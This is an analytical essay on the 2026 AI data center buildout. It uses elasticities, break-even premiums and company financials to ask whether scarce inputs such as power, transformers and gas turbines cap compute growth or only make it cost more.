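# Do scarce inputs cap the AI compute buildout, or only make it cost more?

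## The compute buildout, its scarce inputs, and what would count as a limit

AI systems run in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. Developers use the chips to train models and then run them for customers. The industry calls the chips' processing capacity "compute". Demand for compute has climbed steeply since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and technology companies have responded with one of the largest peacetime construction programs on record.

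An AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable ("frontier") models and sells access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI.

Before it needs chips, a data center needs land, permits, a power supply, transformers and a few thousand construction workers, and in 2026 most of these are hard to get. An input is a bottleneck when its supply grows more slowly than the buildout's demand for it. By that standard the buildout has several bottlenecks. The dispute is over whether scarce inputs cap the number of data centers that companies can build, or whether companies with a great deal of money will pay more and build them anyway.

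### How large the buildout is

The buildout is usually measured in gigawatts of compute, where one gigawatt of compute is AI hardware that draws one gigawatt of power. That is somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a facility's peak demand, including cooling and other overheads, is roughly 1.2 to 1.4 times the hardware's draw. Two counts of the same site can therefore differ by a fifth or more, depending on whether they include overheads. In November 2026, the Anthropic and Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, was the only site on that list with more than a gigawatt of hardware, at about 1,037 megawatts.

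Epoch AI estimated that worldwide AI power capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, this time counting full facility power. It took chip sales by the five largest makers, multiplied them by each chip's rated power, and multiplied again by 2.5 to account for everything else on the site. The result is the power needed to run every chip sold at full power, though some were not yet running. Epoch AI separately estimated that the chips sold by that date were equivalent to 20 million Nvidia H100s, with perhaps 16 million in operation.

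Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, put additions for 2026 at another 30 gigawatts in an August interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. That makes roughly 60 gigawatts by the end of the year, though the two sources may count capacity differently. Larger figures in the press often cover data centers of every kind, as does the 103 gigawatts from the property firm JLL in EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026).

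Spending has grown about as fast. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had combined capital expenditures of $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026). Their guidance to investors for 2026 totaled $720–740 billion as of October, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and they spent over $210 billion of that in the third quarter. Not all of this is for AI. Of Amazon's $78.7 billion that quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), puts worldwide spending on AI data centers in 2026 at almost $1 trillion, and Patel's figure is slightly higher. In the United States, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double the earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

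### One gigawatt, from empty land to first use

OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, is close to a gigawatt and unusually well documented. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes an 875-acre plot, $32 billion of construction and computing equipment, about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, and a plan to reach 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began.

A developer first looks for a plot near a gas pipeline or a strong transmission line, in a state with light rules, and then applies for building, water and air-quality permits. Under the US Clean Air Act, a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces much heavier permitting. A gigawatt's worth of diesel generators could pass that threshold within hours, which is a large part of why data centers reserve diesel for emergencies. Companies rarely publish how long it takes to secure land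 and permits, so most quoted build times leave this stage out.

Power has the longest lead time, the wait between order and delivery. A data center can connect to the grid, which may require the local utility to build new lines and substations, or it can draw power from its own plants on site. Small gas turbines take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, and large, more efficient plants take 36 to 48. Abilene is using on-site gas first and the grid later. Across the US projects that Phillips-Robins and colleagues examined, sites with their own power took an average of 13 months from start to first operation, and grid-powered sites took 25. For new projects they assume 18 and 30 months, because the queues have lengthened and the sample leans toward fast builders.

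Either route needs transformers, which step voltage up or down between the power source and the racks. The building cannot operate without them, so developers must order them long before the walls are up. Construction crews arrive once the site is clear, and electricians and pipefitters do much of their work late. Epoch AI allows 150 days after the roof is finished to complete the interior, racks and network and begin operation.

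The processors arrive last, along with the memory chips that sit beside them and hold the data they are working on, but their makers have to start much earlier. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware takes about 170,000 wafers of memory and about 60,000 of processors, according to a figure of Patel's that the podcast cites (a wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips). Installation takes weeks or months after delivery, and a large site then opens in phases. Abilene switched on its first 147 megawatts after thirteen months and had about 824 megawatts of hardware running by November 2026. At other sites, getting from construction to operation takes between just over one year and about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

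Costs are spread very unevenly over this sequence. An input's cost share is the fraction of the total cost of compute spent on it. In the third quarter of 2026, Google put about 65% of its technical investment into servers and networking and 35% into data centers. Transformers and electricians' wages are each only part of that 35%. So the inputs with small cost shares come early, and any one of them can delay the expensive ones.

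### The case for a limit, and the reply

Much of the argument so far has been about electricity. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who lists energy among the things AI is made of and adds that "we need more energy". Huang has also argued that China will win the AI race because it builds power capacity faster. *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, raises the same worry.

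*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls access to electricity "the binding constraint" on American compute. US generating capacity has grown by 172 gigawatts since 2010, but grid planners count only what they can rely on at peak demand, which is 84% of a coal plant's rated capacity and 13% of a solar farm's. By that measure capacity has stayed flat, so each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region. The wait for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, has reached seven years, and a gas plant with turbines ordered now is unlikely to run before 2030. According to the paper, developers care far more about how soon they get power than about what it costs, and some already own chips they cannot power.

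Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain answered this line of argument in Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025). They argue that US power output stayed flat for decades because demand did not grow, and point out that real electricity prices barely moved. Now that demand is rising, it can be met in several ways, including gas, solar and drawing on the grid when it has spare capacity. Chips cost about ten times as much as power in a frontier data center, so a company that will pay for the chips will pay extra for the electricity. Ho and colleagues expect power problems to add "months — but not years" to construction. Ostrovsky is a little more cautious in a later Epoch AI guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), which says that US supply will "probably" keep up, and that grid connections are the bottleneck but data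 centers can get around it by generating power from gas on site.

CSIS and Epoch AI disagree less than their headlines suggest. CSIS finds no spare capacity at peak demand, while Epoch AI finds it in all the other hours. CSIS also reports that Elon Musk's company xAI, facing a long wait for grid power in Memphis, rented road-portable gas generators that cost far more to run. CSIS uses this example to show how desperate builders are for power, but it is equally good evidence that a builder who pays enough can get some.

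The example doesn't show whether the whole sector can do the same. The supply of rental generators is limited, and xAI may have taken some that another customer would have used. The best evidence at that scale is a count of actual sites. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) report more than 24 gigawatts in advanced construction on 40 campuses, all due in 2027 and most with cooling and electrical equipment already in place outside. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells this data to the industry, but a half-built campus would be hard to make up. They also warn that the shortage could move to chips, which an argument about electricity alone would miss.

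### Three things "shortage" can mean

People use the word "limit" for situations that have little in common. In a hypothetical market, factories make 100 transformers a year and sell them for $1 million each, 80 to utilities and manufacturers and 20 to data center builders. Then the builders decide they want 40.

Suppose the price of a transformer is free to move and rises from $1 million to $1.5 million. The factories add shifts and make 110 transformers instead of 100. The utilities and manufacturers put off some projects and buy 70 instead of 80, so the AI builders get the 40 they want, up from 20. The builders pay a premium of $500,000 on each transformer. A premium is the amount a buyer pays above the former price to get an input, or to get it sooner. Of the builders' 20 extra transformers, 10 are new production and 10 are displacement, which means the builders get them because other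 buyers go without.

Economists describe such responses with elasticities:

- Elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one percent. Here a 50% higher price brought 10% more transformers, so it is 0.2.
- Elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by one percent. For the utilities and manufacturers it is 0.25. For the builders it is zero, which is plausible if transformers are, say, 1% of a project's cost, because the whole increase then adds half a percent to the bill.
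- Elasticity of substitution is how readily producers replace one input with another when relative prices change. Zero means fixed proportions: no number of extra electricians will stand in for a missing transformer. Grid power and on-site power replace each other much more easily.

The factories collect an extra $50 million a year on the 100 transformers they would have made anyway. This is scarcity rent, income above what was needed to get those transformers made.

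Suppose instead that the factories keep the price at $1 million and serve customers in order. They receive 120 orders a year and fill 100. After five years the backlog equals a full year's output, and a new customer waits a year longer than before. A good part of what looks like a physical limit here exists because nobody has raised the price. Somebody may still raise it, since Patel describes speculators who buy gas turbines to resell them to data center builders. The delays still matter in the meantime. In October Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data center about $550 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled.

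Finally, suppose that output is stuck at 100, that a law reserves 80 of them for utilities and manufacturers and forbids resale, and that no other device will do the job. The builders get 20 no matter how much they offer. This is a hard limit, because no affordable price brings more of the input, or a way around it, within the stated period. Fixed output alone would not create a hard limit, since without the law the builders could still double their share by outbidding other buyers. But once AI builders already take nearly all of an input, a higher bid from one mostly takes supply from another, and the total amount of compute stays the same.

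### The test: one, three and ten years

For each input, the question is whether builders can get more of it, or find a way around it, by paying a higher price they can afford. The answer is of little use without a time frame, so the question has to be asked separately for periods of one, three and ten years.

Within a year, the buildout has to rely mostly on the factories, power plants and trained workers that exist today. Money can buy overtime, idle equipment and other customers' places in the queue. Within three years, it can also buy new production lines, and a small gas turbine ordered at the start will be running. A large gas plant may take slightly longer. Within ten years, there is time to build factories and transmission lines, train a new generation of electricians, and develop designs that need less of whatever is scarce.

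Suppliers also have to believe in the demand before they expand, and that takes longer than you would expect from prices alone. Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors inside the machines that print the most advanced chips. Patel says the company accepted only during 2026 that it would need to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, and thinks the economics already justify more than that.

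More time usually eases a shortage, but some of the quickest remedies leave less supply for later years. US utilities are keeping old coal plants open, which frees new power stations to serve data centers instead of replacing the coal. But about 70% of the US coal fleet is at least 40 years old, and CSIS expects closures to slow for now and then speed up from the mid-2030s. An input like this can pass the test at one and three years but fail it at ten.

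## How large a premium AI companies can afford

A shortage is a hard limit only if AI companies can't afford any price that would get around it. They can afford a very large premium on a single input that makes up a small share of their costs. Premiums become harder to afford when several suppliers realize this and raise their prices at the same time.

### The break-even price

Take one megawatt of compute and run it for a year. It earns revenue r and costs c, and a share s of that cost goes on one input, say transformers. Now multiply the price of transformers by m and leave everything else alone. Spending on transformers goes from sc to msc, and the total cost becomes c(1 − s + sm). The company breaks even when that equals r, which happens at a multiple of

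m* = 1 + (r/c − 1) / s

The term r/c − 1 is profit as a fraction of cost. A company whose revenue is 20% higher than its costs, and which spends 5% of those costs on transformers, can pay up to five times the old price for transformers before its profit is gone.

AI labs appear to earn far more than 20% over cost. Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August that compute costs $10–15 million per megawatt-year and that Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt-year. With revenue of $50 million and a cost of $13 million, r/c is 3.85 and m* is about 58. Anthropic could then pay about $58 million for a transformer that used to sell for $1 million and still break even on the megawatt.

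The 5% share is realistic. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives estimates from the research firm Bernstein, which puts transformers at about 5% of the cost of building a data center, generators and turbines at about 6%, and backup power and cooling at about 4% each. If anything, 5% is too high for this purpose, because c is a yearly cost and a transformer outlasts several generations of chips. In a model of a one-gigawatt data center, Epoch AI counts 24% of the price of the servers as a yearly cost, but only 13% of the price of the facility.

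The break-even multiple is an upper limit on how far the price could rise, not a forecast. A buyer only has to outbid the next-highest bidder, and someone would find another way to do the job long before the price rose 58-fold.

### Which megawatts earn $50 million

Patel's $50 million per megawatt applies to inference, the compute that runs models for customers. Patel estimates that inference takes only about 40% of a lab's compute. Another 50% goes to research and 10% to developing the models that the lab releases, and neither earns revenue at the time. Averaged over all the lab's compute, revenue is $20 million per megawatt, which makes r/c about 1.5 and m* about 12.

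Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check of Patel's number. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, according to the amended filing for its stock market listing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Patel puts Anthropic's compute at just under 2 gigawatts at the start of the year and more than 5 at the end. If it had 3.5 to 4 gigawatts over the summer, its annualized revenue was $17–19 million per megawatt of total compute, or $42–48 million per megawatt of inference compute. So Patel's number looks about right for inference, but not for all of the company's compute.

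Some estimates are much higher, including some from Patel's own firm. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, simulated a frontier model running on recent Nvidia hardware and found that it could earn more than $100 million per megawatt-year, compared with about $12 million in rent. That would put m* near 150. But the revenue estimate assumes that the hardware only sells output to software developers at standard prices, and Anthropic's actual revenue per megawatt-year across all its compute is less than a fifth of that estimate.

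OpenAI's figures were weaker, at least in the spring. *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, a comparison of the two companies' finances, divides OpenAI's April revenue rate of $24 billion by its 1.9 gigawatts of compute in 2025. The result is a little under $13 million per megawatt, which is about what the compute cost, and it is too high because OpenAI had added capacity by April. The two labs also account for sales through cloud companies differently. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, when a cloud company sells Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts all of the revenue, then pays for the compute and also pays out a share of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of such sales and did not pay for the compute.

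Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion on $33 billion of revenue over the first nine months of the year, although people who expect the buildout to outbid everyone tend to describe the sector as very profitable. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its multi-year contracts, and on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. The filing also reports much larger net losses, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the $80 billion net loss for the first half came from revaluing convertible notes as Anthropic's stock rose.

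Compute and infrastructure rose from 48% of Anthropic's revenue to 58% in one quarter, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). At 58%, r/c is 1.7 and m* is about 15, which still ignores salaries and Anthropic's other costs. Excluding the donation charge, Anthropic had about $1.4 billion left over in the quarter, while 5% of its compute bill was about $490 million. The price of an input that makes up 5% of the bill could therefore have risen to just under four times its former level before Anthropic broke even. That is still a large increase, but far smaller than a 58-fold one.

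The gap between 58 and four comes largely from research. In Patel's view, a lab earns $50 from $10 of inference capacity and then chooses to spend the profit on training. In principle it could spend the profit on transformers instead, but research is a large part of why labs want the new capacity. Patel thinks a growing share of each added megawatt already goes to research, and a lab that stopped improving its models would not earn $50 million per megawatt for long. A company that means to stay at the frontier has to keep paying for research, so the lower multiples apply.

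These ratios also change quickly. According to Patel, the labs' gross margins were negative until about a year before the interview. With r/c below one, the labs had no break-even premium, and investors were paying for whatever the labs bought. SemiAnalysis argued in May 2026 that the labs had gone from capturing almost none of the value in the AI supply chain to capturing all of it within a year. A multiple calculated in 2025 would have been useless by 2026, and the 2026 multiples may go out of date too.

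### Premiums add up

The formula for m* assumes that only one price rises. In 2026 builders face rising prices for many inputs, and all the premiums come out of the same profit. If input i has cost share sᵢ and its price rises to mᵢ times the old one, the company stays above water only while

s₁(m₁ − 1) + s₂(m₂ − 1) + … ≤ r/c − 1

If ten inputs, each 5% of total cost, became five times as expensive, total cost would triple, from $13 million per megawatt to $39 million. The half of the cost that these inputs make up would grow to two and a half times the old total, and the other half would stay the same. Anthropic's inference business could cover the increase and have $11 million per megawatt left, but hardly any other business could. If all ten suppliers charged the 58-fold price that Anthropic could afford from any one of them alone, total cost would rise almost thirtyfold.

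The table gives the break-even multiple for one input and for ten rising together.

| Business | r/c | One input, 5% share | Ten inputs, 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at $50 million per megawatt, inference only | 3.85 | 58 | 6.7 |
| Anthropic in the third quarter, all compute and infrastructure | 1.72 | 15 | 2.4 |
| Revenue of $50 million on 40% of compute, nothing on the rest | 1.54 | 12 | 2.1 |
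| Compute rental company with a 30% gross margin | 1.43 | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| Any business earning 20% more than its costs | 1.20 | 5 | 1.4 |

The last column shows how much AI companies can afford if costs rise across the whole buildout. In every row except the first, that is not much more than a doubling.

The case of ten inputs at 5% each is slightly artificial. In Bernstein's breakdown, mechanical and electrical systems make up about a third of the construction budget, so a fivefold rise in all their prices would multiply the total by about 2.3. A modest rise in the price of an expensive input is a bigger danger. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a gigawatt of server power at $44 billion, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware. A 50% rise in hardware prices would add as much to the total as an almost eightfold increase in the price of a 5% input.

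Electricity, for example, is cheap relative to its importance. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI reported that chips cost ten times as much as power, so power would still cost less than a third as much as the chips if its price tripled. Epoch AI's later model of a one-gigawatt site puts the total annual cost at $8.5 billion, with grid power at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and servers running at 71% of capacity on average. Those figures imply an electricity bill of about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. Tripling the price of power would add about $1.2 billion a year and raise the total by 14%.

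Even the business in the bottom row of the table could absorb that, though it would have only six percentage points of margin left for everything else. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* makes a similar argument about power plants. Generation is about 7% of the cost of a data center, so paying twice as much to get it sooner might well be worth it.

### What a month is worth

Companies pay most of these premiums to get capacity sooner. A lab that earns $50 million a year per megawatt takes in about $4 billion a month from a gigawatt. A company that rents out the same gigawatt at the ordinary price of $12–13 million a year per megawatt collects about $1 billion a month. SemiAnalysis wrote that opening a 400-megawatt data center six months early is "worth billions". Six months of ordinary rent on 400 megawatts is a bit over $2 billion.

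Suppose a gigawatt site employs 5,000 construction workers at $200,000 each per year. Doubling their pay for a year costs an extra $1 billion, which equals one month of rent or about one week of the lab's revenue. The raise pays for itself if it attracts enough workers to finish the site a month early.

This overstates the gain, since a delay also postpones some of the costs. A lab that hasn't received its compute is usually not paying rent on it yet, so it loses the difference between $50 million and $13 million per megawatt, or about $3.1 billion a month for a gigawatt. The rental company loses the difference between $13 million in rent and Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million for costs, or about $375 million a month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of $550 million for a year's delay at a 100-megawatt site scales to a similar $460 million a month for a gigawatt. The loss climbs back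 toward the full $1 billion if the chips are already sitting in a warehouse, because they go on losing value. A late transformer therefore costs most when everything else at the site is ready.

The company that hires the electricians is often a developer, with much less at stake than an AI lab. Many data centers belong to developers, who put up the building and its power supply and lease it to a tenant that brings the chips. *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma* estimates a developer's revenue at risk at about $150 million per gigawatt-month. At that rate, doubling everyone's pay makes sense only if it saves nearly seven months. The developer QTS paid $55.1 million to bring a project forward by four months, according to a regulatory filing cited in *The Race for the Warm Shell*. This is one of the few observed prices for speed, and it works out to just under $14 million a month, which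 is a significant sum for a developer but negligible for a lab. Labs that want construction to move at the speed their own revenue justifies have to write it into the lease or pay for it directly.

### Sellers of scarce compute take a share

Suppliers have an incentive to overcharge a lab that can afford a large premium. The clearest example is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now also runs the data centers built by xAI. It had a lot of compute running when other companies had only plans, and it priced that compute by what it was worth to the buyer.

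Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after lower initial payments, under a deal disclosed in May 2026 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Google agreed in June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia processors, which it described as bridge capacity, according to The Next Web. That is about $11.50 per processor-hour, compared with around $3 for an ordinary rental. Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) calculate in *Meta Compute* that SpaceX charges Anthropic three times as much per megawatt as its peers charge, and Google four times as much. Patel puts the range at $25–40 million per megawatt.

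A lab can earn $50 million on a megawatt that ordinarily costs $13 million, a difference of $37 million. If SpaceX charges $25 million, it takes $12 million of that difference. If it charges $40 million, it takes $27 million, or nearly three quarters, and the lab keeps $10 million.

The same deal probably explains much of Anthropic's third-quarter loss. At the full rate, the SpaceX contract costs $3.75 billion a quarter. Because either side can leave with 90 days' notice, it most likely makes up most of the $5.0 billion in short-term compute. If SpaceX charges triple the ordinary price, $2.5 billion of that quarterly cost is premium, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion instead of a loss. Anthropic seems to have decided that the customers it would otherwise turn away are worth more than the premium, and it can drop the contract once cheaper capacity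 arrives.

This doesn't necessarily take money away from the buildout. SpaceX also builds data centers, and because it recovers the cost of one in about a year, it has plenty left to spend on turbines. Its AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Musk plans to add 6 to 8 gigawatts in 2027, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think SpaceX can reach about 10 in total by the end of that year. They also expected Meta to copy the approach, since renting out just 200 megawatts at SpaceX's top price would bring in $10 billion a year.

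But other suppliers can see these prices too. Patel asks why Nvidia wouldn't raise the price of its processors, and memory makers the price of memory, if SpaceX can charge $40 million per megawatt. Patel expects the increases to spread down the supply chain over time. Each increase reduces the margin shown in the table as available for transformers and electricians. Some of that money will be scarcity rent, which raises the cost of a gigawatt without adding capacity.

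So far SpaceX's prices are the exception. Although the labs could pay more, Patel expects most compute to keep selling for less than $20 million per megawatt through the end of 2027 because of how builders finance it.

### Paying before the revenue arrives

A typical compute rental company has to sign a customer to a contract lasting several years and borrow against that contract before it can build. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the gross margin at about 30%. The rent is usually settled before construction starts, so if transformers then double in price, the builder has to cover the increase out of that margin or ask the customer to renegotiate a signed agreement. SpaceX and Meta had the balance sheets to build without a customer, so they could wait to sign one until the compute was scarce and ready to use.

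Epoch AI puts the cost of construction at $44 billion per gigawatt. If an input that accounts for 5% of that cost became five times as expensive, a company would have to pay an extra $8.8 billion per gigawatt before the site earned anything. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year. If it spent all of that $131 billion on the premium, it could cover about 15 gigawatts.

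Anthropic has about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, to be paid over roughly two decades. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic has to keep paying even though its customers can leave at any time. A company in that position may hesitate to pay a large premium today, even when its current margins would cover the premium many times over.

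The large technology companies have paid for most of the buildout so far, and they are running out of spare cash. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Any spending above cash flow has to come from savings, borrowing or new investors. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that SemiAnalysis's model estimates about $11 trillion of AI capital spending between 2024 and 2029, including about $5 trillion funded by debt. Borrowing on that scale would raise interest rates for borrowers outside the AI industry.

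Companies with strong balance sheets are already helping companies without them finance data centers and chips. An analyst at SemiAnalysis told Latitude Media that Google guarantees some of the financing for Anthropic's data centers. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a reported $36 billion debt deal, not yet confirmed as closed, in which a separate company would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom would cover part of the risk that the chips lose value. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect Nvidia to help SpaceX pay for Nvidia's own processors. These arrangements let a lab use equipment now and pay for it from future revenue, but they depend on lenders continuing to expect that revenue.

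Patel thinks Anthropic would pay 20% interest to borrow an extra billion dollars, because building its own capacity with that money would still be cheaper than renting from SpaceX. At that rate, if a company borrows to pay a premium two years before a site opens, interest adds 44% to the premium by opening day.

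## How much new supply a higher price brings: gas turbines and transformers

When AI builders pay a premium for turbines, some of the extra turbines they get come from increased production and the rest are diverted from other buyers. The size of each share, and how far the price has to rise, depend mainly on how fast factories can expand and how much of the market AI builders already take.

### The supply that AI builders face

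Let e be the elasticity of supply for the whole market, h the elasticity of demand of all the buyers outside AI, and a the share of the market that AI builders buy. Now raise the price by 1%. Factories produce e percent more. The other buyers, who hold a share 1 − a, cut their purchases by h percent, which frees h(1 − a) percent of the market. AI builders can therefore get an extra e + h(1 − a) percent of the market. Since they previously bought only a fraction a of it, their own purchases grow by

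[e + h(1 − a)] / a

percent. This is the elasticity of supply that AI builders face. It splits into e/a, which is new production, and h(1 − a)/a, which is displacement.

In the earlier transformer example, a was 20%, e was 0.2 and h was 0.25. The formula gives 2, so a 50% price rise doubled the builders' purchases.

The table uses e = 0.2 and h = 0.5. Both numbers are illustrative.

| AI share of the market | Elasticity facing AI builders | From new production | From displacement | Price rise if AI builders buy 10% more |
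|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 0.7% |
| 20% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.3% |
| 33% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 6.3% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 36% |

Elasticity falls mostly because the same percentage increase in purchases takes more of total output as AI builders' market share grows. When they have 5% of the market, buying 10% more takes another 0.5% of total output, compared with 5% when they have half. The rest of the fall comes from having fewer other buyers to outbid. Buying another 1% of total output requires a price rise of 1.5% when AI has a 5% share, 2.2% when it has half, and 5% when it has the whole market. A small buyer can get much more by paying slightly more, so the industry's early experience is a poor guide to what happens at ten times the size.

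The value of h also depends on how manufacturers sell their output. If a manufacturer has already sold its output through 2030 at agreed prices, a builder can't get a turbine promised to a utility by offering the manufacturer more money. The utility would have to sell its place in the queue. Without resale, h is effectively zero for those years, and the elasticity at a 20% share drops from 3 to 1.

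### What tax credits revealed about supply

Economists have tried to measure how the supply of capital goods, such as machinery and vehicles, responds to price by studying investment tax credits. A credit lets a company subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. This raises demand for equipment without changing what it costs to make, roughly as the AI boom does for turbines. If factories can expand easily, the price barely moves and buyers keep the benefit; otherwise, buyers bid up the price and the benefit goes to manufacturers.

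Goolsbee (1998), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, estimated that a 10% investment tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5–7.0%, so suppliers captured between about a third and two thirds of the credit. The effect lasted several years, and wages in the industries that made the equipment rose too. Prices rose most for equipment with large order backlogs or little competition from imports. Goolsbee's estimate of the short-run supply elasticity was around 1, considerably higher than the 0.2 in the table. If AI buyers made half of all purchases and bought 10% more, the price would rise by 4% with an elasticity of 1, instead of 11% with an elasticity of 0.2.

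Later work has been hard on this result. Karl Whelan argued in *Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices* (2000) that changes in the tax incentives had coincided with changes in equipment makers' costs. After controlling for those costs, Whelan found no relationship between the incentives and prices. House and Shapiro, in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*, raised a different problem. A machine that lasts for decades is worth nearly the same whether a company buys it this year or next, so companies will rush to buy during a temporary subsidy until the price has risen by the full amount. In theory this happens however elastic the supply is, and only the quantities reveal the elasticity. (AI builders are an odd fit for that theory, because a few months' delay costs them so much.)

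The most thorough reply, *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives* by House, Mocanu and Shapiro (2019), uses data on 30 types of equipment and 20 types of structure from 1959 to 2009. They reproduced Goolsbee's finding with the original data, but the price effect shrank when they used revised figures and more years. In their estimates, a subsidy worth one percentage point raised purchases of equipment by about 2% and American production by about 1%, with imports supplying most of the difference. They also note that the volume of equipment companies buy varies far more from year to year than its price does, as one would expect if supply were elastic.

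So Goolsbee's average effect was probably too large, at least for ordinary equipment. But Goolsbee found the largest price increases where backlogs were long and there was little import competition, and the turbine market of 2026 fits both conditions quite well. The later studies also looked at subsidies in one country, whose companies could buy from foreign factories that faced no similar surge in demand at home. Imports help less when demand is rising in many countries at once and only three manufacturers supply nearly everyone.

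### Why factories respond late

Factories take time to expand, even when their owners want to. A turbine maker needs new machine tools, people who can run them, and blades that withstand temperatures above the melting point of their own metal. Few suppliers can cast such blades, and those suppliers have to expand too. House and colleagues list specialized labor and the cost of adjusting production among the reasons domestic supply can't simply rise with demand.

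Owners are often reluctant to add production lines. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) notes that the industry had too much capacity for much of the past decade. Even at the same turbine price today, the return on a new line depends on how long the shortage lasts. As a simplified example, suppose a line costs $100 million, takes two years to build, and earns $30 million a year during a shortage but only $5 million a year afterwards. If the shortage lasts another six years, the line earns $120 million over the four years it runs before the shortage ends, $20 million more than it cost. If the shortage lasts another four years, the line earns $60 million during it and needs eight more years to recover the rest of its cost.

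Orders also become less convincing further up the supply chain. Scott Strazik, chief executive of the American turbine maker GE Vernova, told an investor conference in March that a customer can reserve a place on a turbine production line by paying a deposit of 20–25% of the contract price, and may not yet have a site, a construction contractor or a gas supply (GE Vernova, 2026). The company counts a reservation as an order only once the plant is taking shape, usually 6 to 18 months later. In mid-2026 it had 53 gigawatts of orders and 63 gigawatts of reservations.

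A company that makes blades or alloys sees even less of the final demand. Suppose each firm in the chain plans for 80% of the growth that its customer predicts. If builders want 100 more turbines, the turbine maker plans for 80, the blade maker for enough blades for 64, and the alloy maker for enough alloy for 51. A turbine needs all its parts, so the turbine maker can deliver only about half of the increase, even though no firm was especially pessimistic.

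GE Vernova's targets show how slowly a manufacturer commits to expanding during a boom. In October 2025, Utility Dive reported that chief executive Scott Strazik planned to reach 20 gigawatts of turbines a year by the third quarter of 2026 but did not yet see a reason to go further. By December the target was 24 gigawatts a year in 2028. In March 2026 Strazik wanted to learn how much the new machines could produce before spending on more, and expected to revisit the decision in 2027. By July the company was working toward 30 gigawatts a year in 2030. The target had grown by half in nine months, but the turbines from the last increase will arrive five years after the October 2025 report.

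### Gas turbines

GE Vernova is one of three global makers of these turbines, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026). The others are Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi. By January, GE Vernova had raised production several times in 16 months but was still sold out through 2028.

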